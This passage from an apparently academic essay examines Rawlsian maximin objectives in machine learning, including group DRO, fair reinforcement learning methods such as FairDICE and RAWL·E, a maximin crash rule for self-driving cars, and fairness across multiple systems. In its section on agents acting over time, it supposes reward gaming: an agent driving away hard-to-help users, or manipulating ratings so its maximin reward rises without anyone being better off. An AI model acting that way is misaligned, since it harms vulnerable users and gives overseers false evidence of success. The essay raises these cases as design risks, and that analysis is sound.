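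As with minimax regret, these guarantees do not depend on how low a group's benchmark is, so they give the worst-off group no priority. They also rely on assumptions about the zero point and scale of utility, since Brodkey and colleagues place everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and give everyone the same $\beta$. For example, a group with a welfare of 0.5 out of a possible 0.6 has a distortion of 1.20, but adding 0.4 to all its utilities would lower this to 1.11.

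Better data would help with part of the problem. If each annotator makes only one choice, a population that is indifferent between two replies looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two choices per annotator can be enough to distinguish these populations under certain conditions. Response times may also reveal how strongly people feel. Neither kind of data shows how satisfied one person is compared with another. To compare them, a developer needs a reference point that has the same value for everyone. Aouad and colleagues assume an "outside option", such as getting no reply, that has a utility of zero for every user. But someone who relies on the model for medical advice loses more from getting no reply than someone who can call a doctor.

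Developers can identify the worst-off group most directly by using evidence other than choices between replies, such as income, health or access to alternatives. Buijsman's order for lending decisions would work here too. The developer would first identify the most vulnerable users and then ask what they need from the model. Using such evidence would also make priority harder to manipulate. Under a worst-group objective, annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences, and Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that methods like theirs are vulnerable to such misreporting.

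### Groups of maths problems

Group DRO for language models can use groups of problems instead of groups of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* groups maths problems by how often the model has recently solved them, so problems move between groups as the model improves. It measures success by pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is correct.

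The paper tests two methods separately. One gives more weight to groups with high losses, and the other gives problems in those groups more attempts without increasing the average number per problem. Compared with group relative policy optimisation, which treats all problems alike, the first method raised pass@8 by an average of 10.6% and the second by 10.1% across three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These gains are relative, so a baseline pass@8 of 50% would rise to about 55%.

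The method is mathematically the same as before, but the comparability problem disappears because every question has a correct answer and the same computer check marks all the attempts. But as with the Waterbirds images, nobody is worse off when the model gets a question wrong. The extra weight is meant to make the model better at mathematics overall.

The weight moves to problems at the edge of what the model can solve, rather than to the ones it finds hardest. Training scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem, so if all of them fail, they all score the same and the problem adds almost nothing to the loss. This is an efficient way to teach mathematics, since the model can return to the hardest problems once it has improved. If the same method were applied to people, it would give the least weight to those the model always fails to serve well.

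## Worst-off objectives for agents that act over time

An agent that acts over time changes the situation it will face next. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a logistics company whose agent learns to maximise completed deliveries. Deliveries increase, but service to some places gets much worse. When the engineers raise the reward for delivering to those places, the agent starts neglecting other places.

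Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. To protect the worst-served customers, a developer can define a separate return $G_i$ for each affected party $i$ and apply maximin, or a milder welfare function, to these returns.

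### The worst environment and the worst-off person

Two kinds of reinforcement learning use almost the same formula:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[G] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \min_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_i].$$

Robust reinforcement learning has a single return $G$ and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of ways the developer thinks the environment might respond to the agent's actions. The welfare-based approach has one environment but several people. Both, like group DRO, are games against an opponent. The opponent picks the environment in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and a person in *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025).

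An example adapted from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how the two differ. An agent can press one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing, but the developer doesn't know which. Always pressing the same button has a worst case of 0, whereas tossing a coin to choose has an expected reward of ½ in either environment. Now suppose the developer knows that the first button gives 1 to Ann and the second gives 1 to Bob. Tossing a coin again raises the lowest expected reward to ½. However, only one of the two environments was real, whereas Ann and Bob both exist and one of them will get nothing.

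A test that reveals which button works would also remove the developer's need for a robust policy, but no amount of information about Ann and Bob would remove the conflict between them. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) objects that worst-case training is overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as the agent's adversary. This objection doesn't apply to a welfare objective, because the worst-off person is real rather than a hypothetical danger.

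A policy can meet one objective and fail the other. A delivery policy that works well during storms and road closures may still serve the same village poorly in all weather. Another may serve every village equally in normal traffic but fail in a storm. A developer who wants both kinds of protection can take the minimum over environments and people together.

### Ex ante and ex post

In the coin toss between Ann and Bob, we have to choose whether to judge people's prospects before the toss (ex ante) or their results after it (ex post), a choice that seldom arises with a single prediction. Suppose one policy tosses a fair coin to decide whether Ann gets 10 and Bob nothing, written (10, 0), or Bob gets 10 and Ann nothing. Another policy gives each of them 4 for certain.

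| Policy | Expected returns | Lowest expected return (ex ante) | Expected lowest return (ex post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Certain (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Ex ante maximin selects the coin and ex post maximin selects the certain outcome. No policy can score higher ex post than ex ante if the welfare function is concave, as maximin, Nash welfare and the generalised Gini functions are.

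Fan and colleagues optimise the ex post score because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs. In their work on portfolios of policies, Kim and colleagues suggest using the ex post score for a policy that runs once and the ex ante score for one that runs many times while its rewards accumulate.

If Ann and Bob face the same choice 100 times, the certain policy gives each of them 400. With a new coin toss each time, whoever ends up with less gets about 460 on average. The coin overtakes the certain policy on this ex post measure at the 16th round. Taking turns is better than either, because each person gets exactly 500. This comparison assumes that later benefits make up for earlier losses, which is reasonable for desserts but not for insulin doses.

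### Why the agent needs a memory

Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks a long problem into steps. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, and the agent can ignore past rewards because they add the same amount to every option. Maximin does not work this way, because the lowest total reward is not always the sum of the lowest rewards at each step. If Ann receives 10 at the first step and Bob receives 10 at the second, the lowest reward at each step is 0, but the lowest total is 10.

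Siddique and colleagues show that past rewards can reverse the right choice. Their example uses a generalised Gini function that gives the worse-off party a weight of 0.8 and the better-off party 0.2. The agent has earned 10 for one party and nothing for the other, and it has one action left.

| Last action | Reward | Score of this reward alone | Total with past rewards | Score of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
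| First | (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| Second | (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

An agent without memory takes the second action because that action divides the last reward equally. But the first action makes the totals equal and scores higher.

The usual remedy is to add a running tally $R_t$ of each party's rewards to the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, then define the reward at each step as the change in welfare $W$:

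$$W(R_t + r_t) - W(R_t).$$

Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $W(R_T) - W(0)$, so ordinary methods can maximise the welfare of the final totals. In the example, past rewards of (10, 0) have a welfare of 2, so the first action's reward is 8 and the second's is 5.

The paper's stated aim is the welfare of people's expected returns, which is an ex ante measure, but the expected value of $W(R_T)$ is an ex post measure. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the coin toss between Ann and Bob has a welfare of 5 ex ante and 2 ex post, while the certain policy scores 4 on both. An agent trained on these step rewards would therefore learn the certain policy, although the coin toss scores higher on the stated aim.

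Fan and colleagues give a household example, in which an AI assistant buys desserts for people with different tastes and needs to know who got their favourite in earlier weeks. Keeping track of this may be easier for an agent built on a language model because, as the paper on inference-time alignment points out, a language model's past output stays in its context, whereas a standard reinforcement-learning policy observes only the current state. However, a record of past desserts doesn't solve the problem of comparing rewards between people.

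Keeping track of each person's total also greatly increases the number of states. With four people and whole-number totals from 0 to 100, each original state has about 104 million possible tallies. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising ex post Nash welfare is hard even when chance plays no part. The problem includes dividing indivisible items among people, because each step can present one item and each action can give it to a different person. No efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best division in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

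Ex ante welfare is easier to optimise because expected returns depend linearly on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Suppose one action gives two parties (1, 4) and another gives them (3, 1). Always taking the same action leaves someone with 1. If the agent takes the first action 40% of the time, each party's expected return is 2.2, which is the ex ante maximin value.

FairDICE, Kim and colleagues' method for optimising α-fairness, uses this linear structure to learn from recorded data alone. Under Nash welfare, it takes the first action about 58% of the time in this example, which gives the parties expected returns of 1.83 and 2.75. It learns a weight for each party equal to one divided by that party's expected return, or about 0.55 and 0.36. An agent that only maximised the weighted reward could not identify the fair policy from these weights, because both actions have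 a weighted reward of exactly 2 and any mixture of them is equally good. FairDICE also penalises policies that move away from the recorded behaviour, and Kim and colleagues prove that this penalty makes the fair policy the only best policy under the learned weights.

### Results of the new methods

Kim and colleagues tested FairDICE in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent started in one room, and each of the other three contained a goal that rewarded a different party. The training data were 300 recorded runs in which the agent moved at random. The agent favoured the nearest goal when trained to maximise total return, but visited all three about equally when trained for Nash welfare. Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal and one third when one of three parties gets everything, rose from 0.500 to 0.996. Total return fell only from 0.086 to 0.082, so the method did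 not achieve equality by levelling down.

*[Re] FairDICE* (Adema, Galliamov and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result exactly with the original code but found an error in the experiments on simulated robots. The program gave every recorded action the same weight, so it imitated the data and ignored welfare. The original authors confirmed the error. With the code corrected, FairDICE clearly beat plain imitation on one robot dataset, but its results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, and with most settings it did worse than imitation.

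The replication also tested training on unfair recorded behaviour. When 80% of the recorded visits in the four-room building were to one goal, Jain's index reached only 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. In a harder test, the agent acted as the government of a society of 100 people in five groups. At each step, it chose among seven ways to distribute a unit of reward, and groups that had done well earlier got more favourable options later. FairDICE came close to a fair policy after training on random decisions but failed after training on decisions by an unfair government. Real institutions' records consist of their own past decisions, which may also be unfair.

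Work on generalised Gini functions in deep reinforcement learning goes back at least to *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The more recent methods by Siddique and colleagues learn a set of policies for different weights. They had the highest Gini welfare in three simulations, which is not surprising because they were trained on that score. In a simulation of conserving sea otters and the abalones they eat, giving the agent a memory helped, and letting it choose actions at random with learned probabilities helped further. The "parties" in the other two simulations were types of resource and products in an online shop, which cannot be badly off.

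The method in the paper on inference-time alignment leaves a trained policy unchanged and adjusts its choices during use. A separate network estimates how much each action would add to final welfare, and the method shifts probability towards the actions with higher estimates. The next table shows results from a simulated farm with four crops that regrow at different speeds. PPO, A2C and DQN are standard learning algorithms.

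| Algorithm | Ordinary: total reward | Worst crop | Adjusted: total reward | Worst crop | Trained on Gini: total reward | Worst crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 804 | 0.03 | 483 | 52.12 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 695 | 0.02 | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 639 | 0.22 | 619 | 0.05 |

Siddique and colleagues conclude that the adjustment improves fairness without sacrificing efficiency, since it made the four returns less unequal and raised the total by 15% to 21%. It achieved almost nothing by the maximin standard, because the worst crop's return stayed at practically zero. Only PPO trained directly on the Gini function raised that return above this level, but it reduced the total reward by 31% and its results varied widely between runs. The adjustment did better in the otter simulation, where the adjusted agents kept the smaller population higher than the other methods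 did.

### RAWL·E: agents that learn to share

The systems above have one decision-maker, but Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, trained four agents to take account of each other. The agents move around a grid, where they can pick berries, eat them or throw them to one another. An agent's health falls at every step and rises when it eats. Its well-being is the number of steps it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries.

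There are two settings. In the "capabilities" setting, short agents can harvest only berries on the ground and tall agents only berries in trees. In the "allotment" setting, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others.

A RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after each action. It gets an extra reward of 0.4 if the action raised the lowest level and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have raised the level but did something else. The baseline agents get neither. To keep the comparison fair, Woodgate and colleagues reduced the RAWL·E agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1.0 to 0.8. Both kinds of agent get 0.5 for throwing a berry, so the baseline agents also have some reason to cooperate.

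Much of the difference in behaviour comes from the immediate rewards. A baseline agent gets 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing it. When a RAWL·E agent could help the worst-off agent, it gets $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ for eating and $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$ for throwing. RAWL·E is closer to prioritarianism than to maximin, because a large enough reward for something else would outweigh the 0.4 term.

Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps in each setting:

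| Average per episode | Capabilities: baseline | RAWL·E | Allotment: baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of episode in steps | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

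In the allotment setting, the lowest well-being was 51% higher and total well-being was 16% higher, so helping the worst-off agent did not reduce the group's total. Because a throw only moves well-being from one agent to another, the higher total must come from agents gathering more berries or living longer. The fewest berries eaten by any agent did not differ significantly in either setting, and the effect on episode length was very small.

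The agents also developed norms, which Woodgate and colleagues define as behaviours that at least 90% of the agents adopt. One norm among RAWL·E agents was to throw a berry when they had high health, a moderate supply and a neighbour with low well-being. In the allotment setting, RAWL·E agents used cooperative norms about 42 times on average, compared with 26 for baseline agents.

The main limitation is that every agent observes everyone's well-being directly, which no agent could do with real people. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple. The published settings also don't fully match the results. Under those settings, an agent starts with a health of 5 and loses 0.01 per step, so it could go 500 steps without eating, yet in some episodes all the agents died before step 50.

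Another weakness is that the reward ignores the size of a change. Suppose the lowest well-being falls from 10 to 4 in one step and then rises by one point in each of the next six. An agent that caused all these changes would lose at most 0.4 in reward and gain 2.4, although the lowest well-being has only returned to its starting level. A reward equal to the change in the lowest well-being would add up to zero. Woodgate and colleagues do not report agents exploiting this, but a more capable agent might.

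### When actions decide who is worst off

An agent, like a classifier, can affect people who are missing from its data. A delivery robot that treats all its customers fairly may still block the pavement for a wheelchair user who has never ordered anything, and that harm isn't included in any reward. All the welfare-based methods above need a separate reward for each party, and the one that adjusts a trained policy also needs to observe those rewards during use.

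Users can also drop out of the group being measured. If three users have well-being levels of 1, 6 and 7 and the first stops using the service, the lowest level among the remaining users rises from 1 to 6, although nobody is better off. An agent with a maximin reward could therefore increase its reward by driving away the users who are hardest to help. To prevent this, the developer has to keep counting users after they leave.

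An agent's actions can change who is worst off. In the conservation simulation, helping the otters may leave the abalones worst off, because the otters eat them. An agent that always helps whoever is currently worst off may alternate between the two, like the logistics company in the opening example. It may also miss investments. Suppose Ann is at 3 and Bob at 4, and the agent can either raise Ann by 1 today or repair a road that will raise both by 5 next month. An agent that applies maximin at each step helps Ann, while one that applies it to final outcomes repairs the road.

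Discounting makes this harder to judge. If each step reduces the value of later rewards by 10%, a benefit of 10 that arrives after 20 steps counts as only 1.2. Someone due to receive a large benefit later may therefore appear worst off now. Discounting is convenient for training, but it is a poor way to compare people who are served at different times.

Outside a simulation, the agent has to rely on proxies for well-being, such as ratings or complaints, which its own actions can influence. Suppose three households rate a service 2, 6 and 7. The agent could raise the lowest rating to 6 by fixing the first household's problem, or by asking that household for ratings only on good days. Both earn the same reward, and the second may be easier. Maximin makes this problem worse because the whole reward depends on the lowest rating, while under an average the same false improvement would earn only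 a third as much. Developers can reduce the risk by measuring well-being in ways the agent cannot influence, such as independent surveys that include former users.

A maximin agent may also spend all its effort on one person it can hardly help. Suppose the agent has ten hours to divide among three people with levels of 2, 5 and 5. Each hour raises the first person's level by 0.01, or either of the others' by 1. A maximin agent spends all ten hours on the first person and ends with 2.1, 5 and 5. Dividing the hours equally between the other two would give 2, 10 and 10. This is Harsanyi's objection again, except that a single policy may repeat the choice every day for years.

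Minimax regret would avoid this, but the developer would have to train a separate agent to serve each person alone. A power mean with a moderate exponent is simpler. If the agent cannot help the first person, it needs at least a leximin tie-break to have any reason to help the others. RAWL·E instead sets the extra reward to zero when no action can raise the lowest well-being, so the agent's other rewards determine what it does.

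### A car that applies maximin

Derek Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a well-known rule for crashes that a self-driving car cannot avoid. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre with the highest minimum chance. Geoff Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that this rule gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person.

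An invented example shows the force of the objection. Five people are in danger. If the car brakes, one of them has a 10% chance of survival and the other four have 99% each. If it swerves, that one person has an 11% chance and the others have 12% each. The rule requires the car to swerve, because swerving raises the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 11%, even though it reduces the expected number of survivors from 4.06 to 0.59.

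A supporter of maximin could reply that the rule judges people at the wrong moment. The next table assumes that each person is equally likely to be in any of the five positions and that their chances of survival are independent.

| When the choice is judged | Measure | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows their position | Each person's chance of survival | 81% | 12% |
| As the crash begins | Lowest chance of survival | 10% | 11% |
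| After the crash | Chance that everyone survives | 9.6% | 0.002% |

Maximin favours swerving only at the moment the crash begins. Before anyone knows their position, a car that brakes is better for all five. After the crash, the worst-off person is alive only if everyone is, so ex post maximin maximises the chance that all five survive, which also favours braking.

Neither alternative is fully satisfactory. People in real traffic are not equally likely to be in every position. Some walk and cycle far more than others, and a rule that is best on average could put these people at greater risk on every trip. If one person is certain to die whatever the car does, the ex post version ranks all manoeuvres equally, including one that kills the other four, unless leximin breaks the tie.

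## Whether fairness in each system adds up to fairness in society

Developers might build maximin into a lender's model, a hospital's booking system and a city's school-admissions software, but how well off someone is depends on all these systems together. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that the overall distribution may violate the difference principle even if every separate decision satisfies it.

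### Two rounds of awards

One online illustration of this argument has two students, Dana and Eli, and two rounds of scholarships.

| Awards to (Dana, Eli) | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 5) |
| Round 2 | (2, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Total | (4, 4) | (8, 7) |

In each round, the extra money does not help the student who gets less. A committee that allows inequality only when it helps the worst-off therefore picks the equal awards both times, and both students end up with 4. Under the unequal awards, even the worse-off student would have had 7.

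The example depends on that strict rule. Maximin is indifferent in both rounds because the lowest award is always 2, and leximin picks the unequal awards because they leave nobody worse off. Rawls's principle has been hard to interpret on this point. *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, by Shenoy and Martin, distinguishes two readings, one of which, his lexical version, would approve the unequal awards. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses reciprocity, meaning that the better-off may gain only if the least advantaged gain too, and on that reading the committee is right to refuse.

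Leximin also fails, in a different example. Suppose Ann and Bob face two rounds, each offering a choice between an equal option of (3, 3) and an unequal option, which is (2, 9) in the first round and (9, 2) in the second. Leximin picks (3, 3) both times, for a total of (6, 6), when the unequal options would have given them (11, 11).

Milder forms of priority have the same problem. Suppose a ranking ignores who gets which share and places an equal split $(c, c)$ above some unequal split $(a, b)$ with a larger total. It then also places $(c, c)$ above $(b, a)$. If one round offers $(c, c)$ or $(a, b)$ and the next offers $(c, c)$ or $(b, a)$, choosing by this ranking gives each person $2c$ instead of the larger $a + b$. Nash welfare, for example, ranks (3, 3) above (1, 8) because the product is 9 instead of 8, so it can lead to (6, 6) when (9, 9) was available. The utilitarian sum avoids this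 because picking the highest total in every round also gives the highest total overall.

### When the same people lose each time

If the unequal option were (2, 9) in both rounds, it would leave Ann with 4 and Bob with 18. Leximin's (6, 6) would then be the best result for the worst-off. In general, if $u_{it}$ is the benefit that person $i$ gets from decision $t$,

$$\min_i \sum_t u_{it} \;\ge\; \sum_t \min_i u_{it}.$$

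The left side is the worst-off person's total, and the right side adds up the lowest benefit in each decision. Maximin in every decision makes the right side as large as possible, which guarantees a minimum for the worst-off person's total. If the same person comes off worst under every option in every decision, the two sides are equal, and separate maximin choices also make the worst-off person's total as large as possible. If different people come off worst in different decisions, the guaranteed minimum may be far below a total that everyone could have had.

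Suppose each of ten services can give either a benefit of 2 to every user, or a benefit of 1 to a fifth of users and 3 to the rest. Under maximin, each service gives every user 2.

| After ten services | 2 for everyone | 1 or 3, with independent bad luck | 1 or 3, with the same people losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total of the worst-served tenth | 20 | 21.2 | 10 |
| Share of people with less than 20 | 0% | 0.6% | 20% |

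If people's bad luck in each system is independent, even the worst-served tenth do better under the option that maximin rejects. The unluckiest person among 10,000 would still probably get only 14 or 16, so maximin applied to individuals favours the certain benefit. But Rawls's least advantaged are a broad class, and for a class as large as the worst-served tenth, applying maximin separately in each system is a mistake unless disadvantages overlap.

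There are reasons to expect the same people to lose across unrelated systems. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who documented how marginalised people face more data collection when they claim public benefits, and how agencies then use the data to single them out for scrutiny. He also cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's point that a credit score can help cause the default it predicts, because someone labelled a risk pays more for a loan. Neither observation measures how often the same people lose, and the case for using maximin in each system depends heavily on that figure.

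### Other kinds of fairness

Franke's objection belongs to a wider debate about whether fair parts make a fair whole. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, proved that no non-trivial theory of fairness can guarantee that they do. Wintein and Heilmann (2018), in *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation*, reply that some theories avoid the problem, particularly those from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group produces. A standard rule, the Shapley value, gives each member their average contribution over every order in which the group could form. A member's shares from two projects add up to their share from both projects combined. But the rule bases shares on contribution, so it offers little to someone who is badly off because they can contribute nothing.

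Systems that each treat groups equally may not do so in combination either. Suppose job applicants must pass two automated tests, and each test passes half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both tests, while women's results on the two are independent, half the men get through but only a quarter of the women. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) show in *Fairness Under Composition* that classifiers that are fair in isolation can form an unfair system, and that developers can sometimes combine seemingly unfair parts into a fair one. They mostly study individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, but find that group measures can mislead in the same way.

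Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study decisions made in stages, where later results depend on who is left. Their example is a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. It might hire two equally able people with equal probability but always place one of them beside a stronger colleague, so that only the other can be promoted. They find that the unfairness can be arbitrarily large with just two stages and that naive auditing cannot uncover it. The designers of the two stages have to coordinate to some extent to prevent it, although the first stage need not fix every detail of the second.

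### What Rawls applied the principle to

None of this refutes the difference principle as Rawls meant it, since he reserved it for a society's basic structure. By that he meant the way institutions such as the constitution, the forms of property, the economy and the family work together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four stages in Rawls's theory, in which people choose principles of justice, then a constitution, then laws, and finally apply the laws to particular cases. The difference principle guides the third stage, when legislators know the relevant facts about their economy. Rawls kept it out of the constitution, so judges cannot use it to second-guess the legislature about which policies help the least advantaged most. An official deciding a single claim follows the rules and does not ask which decision would do most for the worst-off. A model scoring one loan application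 seems closer to that official than to a legislature.

Developers still need some standard for such a model. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* draws on Jon Elster's work on "local justice", or how particular institutions allocate particular goods, and suggests choosing among middle-range principles, which are less sweeping than a theory for a whole society. For instance, a clinic could give appointments to the patients with the most urgent medical need without knowing who is worst off in life overall.

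Prindle Institute (2026) uses Rawls's restriction to question whether fairness can apply to algorithms at all. This argument holds only if algorithms fall outside the basic structure, and Gabriel denies that they do. He argues that society's main institutions are made up of both human and technical elements, and that AI increasingly shapes how those institutions distribute benefits. His examples include systems that help decide who gets bail, public housing, welfare payments or a mortgage.

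Gabriel gives two Rawlsian grounds for applying principles of justice to such systems. The first is "background justice". Many individually acceptable transactions can gradually leave some people so poor that they have to accept whatever the powerful offer, so institutions have to counteract this. AI systems now do part of this work when they assess claims for credit or welfare. The second is that these systems profoundly affect people's life chances.

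On this view, a system fails if it leaves the worst-off worse off in absolute terms, whatever its other benefits. It may also fail if it improves their position but another design would have helped them more. Gabriel is less sure that the principles apply directly to search engines and recommendation systems, which have profound effects but an unclear role in background justice. Even where the principles don't, he thinks developers have a duty not to undermine just institutions.

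Gabriel's test is whether an AI system does as much as possible for the least advantaged member "of that system". Franke's objection applies again if each system is tested separately. Two welfare agencies in a situation like the Ann and Bob example could both pass the test and leave everyone with 6 instead of 11. Comparing designs by their effect on people's overall position would better fit Gabriel's own account of the basic structure, but that test is much harder to carry out.

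Scholars also dispute the boundary of the basic structure. Samuel Freeman, writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, discusses the position that the difference principle should help determine property, contract and even tort law. He has defended a similar view with modest departures. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, would give private providers of influential technologies some of the responsibilities of basic institutions. Buijsman takes the middle position that Rawls's theory is not meant to govern every algorithmic decision, but that companies' actions do affect how society is structured.

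### Redistribution, or one system for everything

*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, agrees that applying the difference principle locally is not enough and supports this with examples and simulations. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more to reduce inequality, and it expresses doubt that Rawlsian principles are practical here.

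Taxes can respond to a person's total income, whatever its source. In the earlier case where Ann loses both times, she ends up with 4 and Bob with 18. If the government takes 7 from Bob and gives it to Ann, both have 11. Even if half the money is lost in the transfer, Ann has 7.5 and Bob has 11, so both are better off than under leximin, which would give them 6 each. If such transfers really happen, the worst-off may do best when separate systems aim for the highest total.

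Later redistribution can make up for lost money but not for a missed cancer or a wrongful arrest. Gabriel adds that it cannot replace every earlier intervention, especially where people's self-respect is at stake. A developer who relies on redistribution is also assuming that a legislature will carry it out.

A defender of maximin could instead point to a system so broad that few other systems' effects would have to be added to its own. For example, a government might use one system to set every household's taxes, benefits and health-insurance premiums each month. If the legislature chose maximin as the objective, subject to basic liberties and equal opportunity, this would look much more like Rawls's own use of the principle than maximin in a loan model does.

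Even this system would be only part of the basic structure. Suppose it can give the poorest households either 100 a month in cash or housing worth 60, and selects the cash. If landlords' pricing software raises rents by 70 in response, the households keep only 30 and would have done better with the housing. The system's designers would have to predict how landlords, employers and other software will react.

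### What separate agents would need to know

Suppose two agents each make one of the decisions about Ann and Bob, and both want to raise the lower of the two *overall* totals. That total depends on what both agents do:

| Lower total | Second agent picks (3, 3) | Second agent picks (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks (3, 3) | 6 | 5 |
| First agent picks (2, 9) | 5 | 11 |

Each agent does best by matching the other. If both expect equal splits, neither can improve the result by changing its choice alone, and Ann and Bob each stay at 6. A running tally of past benefits helps a single agent that acts over time, but it does not solve this problem. Once the first agent has chosen (3, 3), a second agent with a perfect tally will choose (3, 3) too, because (9, 2) would leave Bob with 5. The agents need to know each other's plans as well as people's current positions.

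Fairness across systems also depends on whether benefits from different sources add up. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* describes ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive when only forty are available. If two agents hold twenty units each and both divide them equally, everyone gets four units and dies. If each agent instead gives five units to each of four people, eight survive if the agents choose different people, but only four survive if they choose the same ones.

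A shared record of everything each person receives would help the agents coordinate, but it would seriously invade people's privacy. It could also create the overlap it was meant to correct if lenders and employers used it to avoid the same people. The agents would still need a common scale for comparing a loan with a hospital appointment.

A less intrusive option is for a public body to publish a weight for each group and have every agent maximise the weighted sum of benefits. The agents' weighted sums add up to the weighted sum of people's totals, so the agents wouldn't need to know anyone's total. With equal weights, both agents in the table choose the unequal splits, and Ann and Bob get 11 each. If Ann would get the smaller share both times, the body would have to give her more than six-sevenths of the weight for the agents to choose (3, 3). The body therefore still needs to know how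 far disadvantages overlap, but it could estimate this from a sample survey. Weights cannot produce every outcome, as the compromise between models X and Y showed, so the agents would sometimes still have to plan together.
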